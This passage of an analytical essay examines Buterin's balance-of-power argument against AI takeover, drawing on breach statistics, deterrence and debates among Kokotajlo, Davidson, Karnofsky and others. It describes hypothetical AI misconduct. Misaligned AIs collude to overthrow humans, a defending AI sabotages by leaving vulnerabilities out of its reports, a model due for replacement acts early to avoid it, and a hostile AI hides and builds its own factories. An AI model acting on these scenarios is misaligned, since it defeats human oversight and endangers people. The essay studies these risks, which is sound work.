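The formula also assumes independence, meaning that one organization being open doesn't change the odds for the others. This assumption fails when organizations share suppliers. Suppose all 50 critical sites use the same remote-support firm, a key stolen from that firm is the only way in, and the chance of such a theft is 1%. The chance that at least one site is open falls from 39.5% to 1%, but the chance that all 50 are open at once rises from practically zero (0.01^50) to 1%, because the same stolen key opens them all.

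The real situation is somewhere between these extremes. If each of 50 sites has its own 1% chance of an opening and a shared supplier adds a 5% chance of opening them all, the chance of at least one opening is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99^50, or about 42.5%. Shared suppliers are common. The thefts through Drift put more than 700 organizations at risk, and SecurityWeek reports that the number of breaches involving a third party rose 60% in a year.

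Buterin's condition in *My response to AI 2027* is that the hostile AI cannot hack every other country's or city's defenses and disable them immediately. One open site out of 50 doesn't violate that condition, but a supplier whose key opens all 50 might. The arithmetic therefore refutes the idea that near-peers could deny a stronger AI every foothold, but it threatens Buterin's condition mainly where the defenses share suppliers, software or administrators.

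### Openings that anyone can use

One could object that a default password gives the strongest AI no special advantage. Weaker AIs and ordinary criminals can use it too, and their attacks prompt repairs, so most of the easy openings should be gone by the time a really dangerous AI arrives.

This does happen, but slowly. Snowflake took more than two years to make MFA compulsory, and most organizations leave many flaws on CISA's list unfixed even though attackers are known to use them. Criminals also ignore openings that don't pay, and staff create new ones every day. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the best defensive AI may go to frontier labs and large companies first. Schools, hospitals and lone software maintainers would then still be using their old defenses against faster attackers.

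The objection still matters because criminals have had cheap footholds in computer systems for years without taking over a country, so a lack of footholds cannot be what stopped them. A stronger AI's advantage would have to come from openings that weaker attackers can't use, or from what it does once inside.

A stronger AI might well have an advantage in persuading people, but nobody has measured how much superhuman persuasion would help. In the 2024 phishing experiment, AI-written emails only matched those of human experts, and a strict call-back rule works against persuasive callers too.

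The case is stronger for long chains of small steps. If a route has 32 steps, as in AISI's simulated company, and we assume a single failure ends the attempt, an attacker who succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the route in 3% of attempts. At 99% per step, the figure is 72%. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the true gap would be smaller, but a modest advantage at each step can still add up to a large one.

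Models of similar strength also differ in which attacks they can carry out. *ExploitGym* (2026) asked models to turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI considers comparable at hacking, both succeeded on 91 targets. Mythos Preview alone succeeded on another 56, and GPT-5.5 alone on another 26. A defender who tested a network with only one of them could miss attacks that the other could carry out.

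Near-peer AIs can defend well against chains made only of permissions, because they can compute these chains and propose a link to remove. A stronger AI would gain more from routes that aren't on any list, such as one that goes through a misled employee and then an unknown flaw.

Speed could matter more than cleverness. On AISI's hardest network, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra about 43. If a company's staff take a day to respond to an alarm, they would usually catch the slower model and miss the faster one. Judging by Irregular's tests, stealth has improved much less so far. But the spies who used BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for more than a year on average, so an intruder may not need superhuman stealth.

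### From a foothold to control of something vital

An attacker who gets into a power company's network does not necessarily control the grid. Owners can separate critical systems from office networks, watch for intruders and throw them out. Cathedral's agents, for example, got into Anthropic's business systems but, according to Anthropic, did not reach the model weights, which is the result separation is meant to produce. Suppose that the 50 critical sites are each open with a probability of 1%, as before, but that isolation and monitoring stop nine intruders out of ten. The chance that the attacker takes control of at least one site is then 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%, compared with a 39.5% chance of getting into at least one.

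Buterin also argues that an AI already in a powerful position would hesitate to attack at all if the attack had a high chance of failing even partially. He makes this deterrence argument about biological weapons, but it applies to hacking as well. *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, a post on Continuations by the investor Albert Wenger, makes a similar case for having many superintelligent AIs, arguing that any one that tried to dominate would have to expect the others to attack and perhaps destroy it.

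Deterrence works best on an AI that loses little by waiting. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord that a model due for replacement within months might have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. Deterrence also applies more to an open attack than to quiet preparation, because an AI faces almost no penalty for keeping a stolen login if nobody notices. Wenger expects superintelligent AIs to avoid attracting each other's attention, which would make them hard to deter and to find.

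Isolation is also rarely complete, since someone has to maintain the isolated system. The separate administrator accounts in Zero Energy did not stop the OpenAI models. Demir and colleagues found a national energy provider's working key on a public web page. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. *The dual-use gap* describes how attackers compromised a widely used package on npm, a public collection of JavaScript software, and affected OpenAI among others. The most advanced labs still depend on the same packages and the same kinds of staff laptops as everyone else.

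An attacker may be able to stop a critical system without reaching it. In late April 2021, criminals got into Colonial Pipeline's office network through an old remote-access account. The account needed only a password, chief executive Joseph Blount later told the US Senate. The criminals launched a ransomware attack on May 7, and as a precaution the company shut down its pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel, for several days. The attack disrupted the pipeline but did not give the criminals control of it, and everyone noticed at once. The case supports the worry that an ordinary staff account can affect something vital, but not the idea that an AI could quietly take over that way.

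### Whether the defenders would defend

So far the near-peer AIs have been on the defenders' side. The most serious published replies to the balance-of-power argument question that.

In the LessWrong discussion that Kokotajlo started about Buterin's essay, the AI researcher Abram Demski objects that AIs would develop the defensive technology in the scenario, and that the best AIs would all be allied in one coalition. They could fail to produce the technology that would stop them, or produce a poor version. Demski doubts that more companies would help, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden argues that several misaligned AIs would be motivated to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains.

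Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* answers the balance-of-power argument in much the same way. Karnofsky writes that if AIs have goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate, a balance among companies and governments doesn't seem to help, because the outcome depends on how the AIs' combined resources compare with those of humans. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra imagines the AIs that run the American and Chinese militaries cooperating against both governments, even though the AIs have different goals.

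It isn't obvious why AIs that want different things would ally with each other rather than with us. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) compares them to two colonial powers that hate each other more than they hate the tribe whose land they want. The tribe tries to play them against each other, but the colonizers meet far more often and understand each other far better, so they can always offer each other a better deal than the tribe can. One commenter replies that AIs partly aligned with humanity would also have common ground and would form a coalition, as the Allies did in the Second World War.

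Tom Davidson makes the best case for the optimists in the discussion with Kokotajlo. He argues that only one AI has to defect to the human side to expose the others, and that humans can make offers openly and back them with legal institutions, while an AI planning a coup must ask its partners to trust a lawbreaker. He grants that humans might fail to pursue useful deals. Finnveden favors offering deals but thinks it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

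Nobody can settle this with today's evidence, but it affects even the modest claim about finding flaws. A near-peer that wanted the leader to succeed could find a vulnerability and leave it out of its report. Davidson suggests comparing an AI's ideas with those of independent experts and treating a striking omission as a sign of sabotage. An omitted software flaw would be weak evidence of sabotage, because honest models miss many flaws too. When Simecek and colleagues ran each model four times on the same code, 62% of the flaws a model found at least once were missing from at least one other run. A defender would therefore need many repeated scans by models from different developers to notice a pattern of omissions.

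### How close the rivals are, and how much they must guard

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that a friendly rival AI could prepare countermeasures in time against any particular plan of attack, but fears that a rival six months behind would lose anyway. The stronger AI could think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their preparations. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic with several companies within three months of the leader, but expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson replies that a six-month lag seems fine if an AI takeover has to wait years for factories and other physical infrastructure.

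Kokotajlo's side of this dispute looks stronger for break-ins. Hacking doesn't require building factories first, and Kim and colleagues found large differences between models available at the same time. Cotra adds that once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a much larger gap in ability. People might then have to "rely entirely on Claude" for protection from Claude itself.

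Existential Risk Observatory makes the familiar point that a defender has to secure many weak spots while an attacker needs only one success. Its "single domain theorem" extends this beyond computers: if the attacker can win in any one area that is enough for a takeover, defending all the others does not help. The Observatory also argues that defending AIs would have to obey the law, so they could not break into a stranger's server to remove an intruder. However, they might have money, public trust and help from the authorities. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, worries that people would not trust even a good AI enough to let it defend them. Tern would face a small version of this problem when deciding whether its defending AI may change settings.

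The argument about many weak spots applies best to gaining a foothold. Once an intruder is inside a well-monitored network, the defender needs only one alarm to work. This is the logic behind layered defenses, which the Observatory itself recommends. Its example is a fictional AI that passes its safety tests and begins copying itself into other systems, but then trips later alarms in time for humans to contain it.

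Other writers doubt there is a general answer. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine published arguments that cyber conflict favors the attacker and nine that it favors the defender. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, concludes that the advantage will vary from tool to tool and that research and policy decisions can shift it.

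Some critics think the near-peers could shut the stronger AI out of every computer and still lose. Seth Herd suggests in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that a hostile AI could avoid well-defended networks and instead hide, build its own robot factories and improve itself until it had better weapons. Kokotajlo notes that a French power grid immune to hacking would not help France defeat an army of robots built in the United States and China. Kokotajlo thinks Buterin's countermeasures could prevent a sudden, total victory, but not defeat in a longer war.
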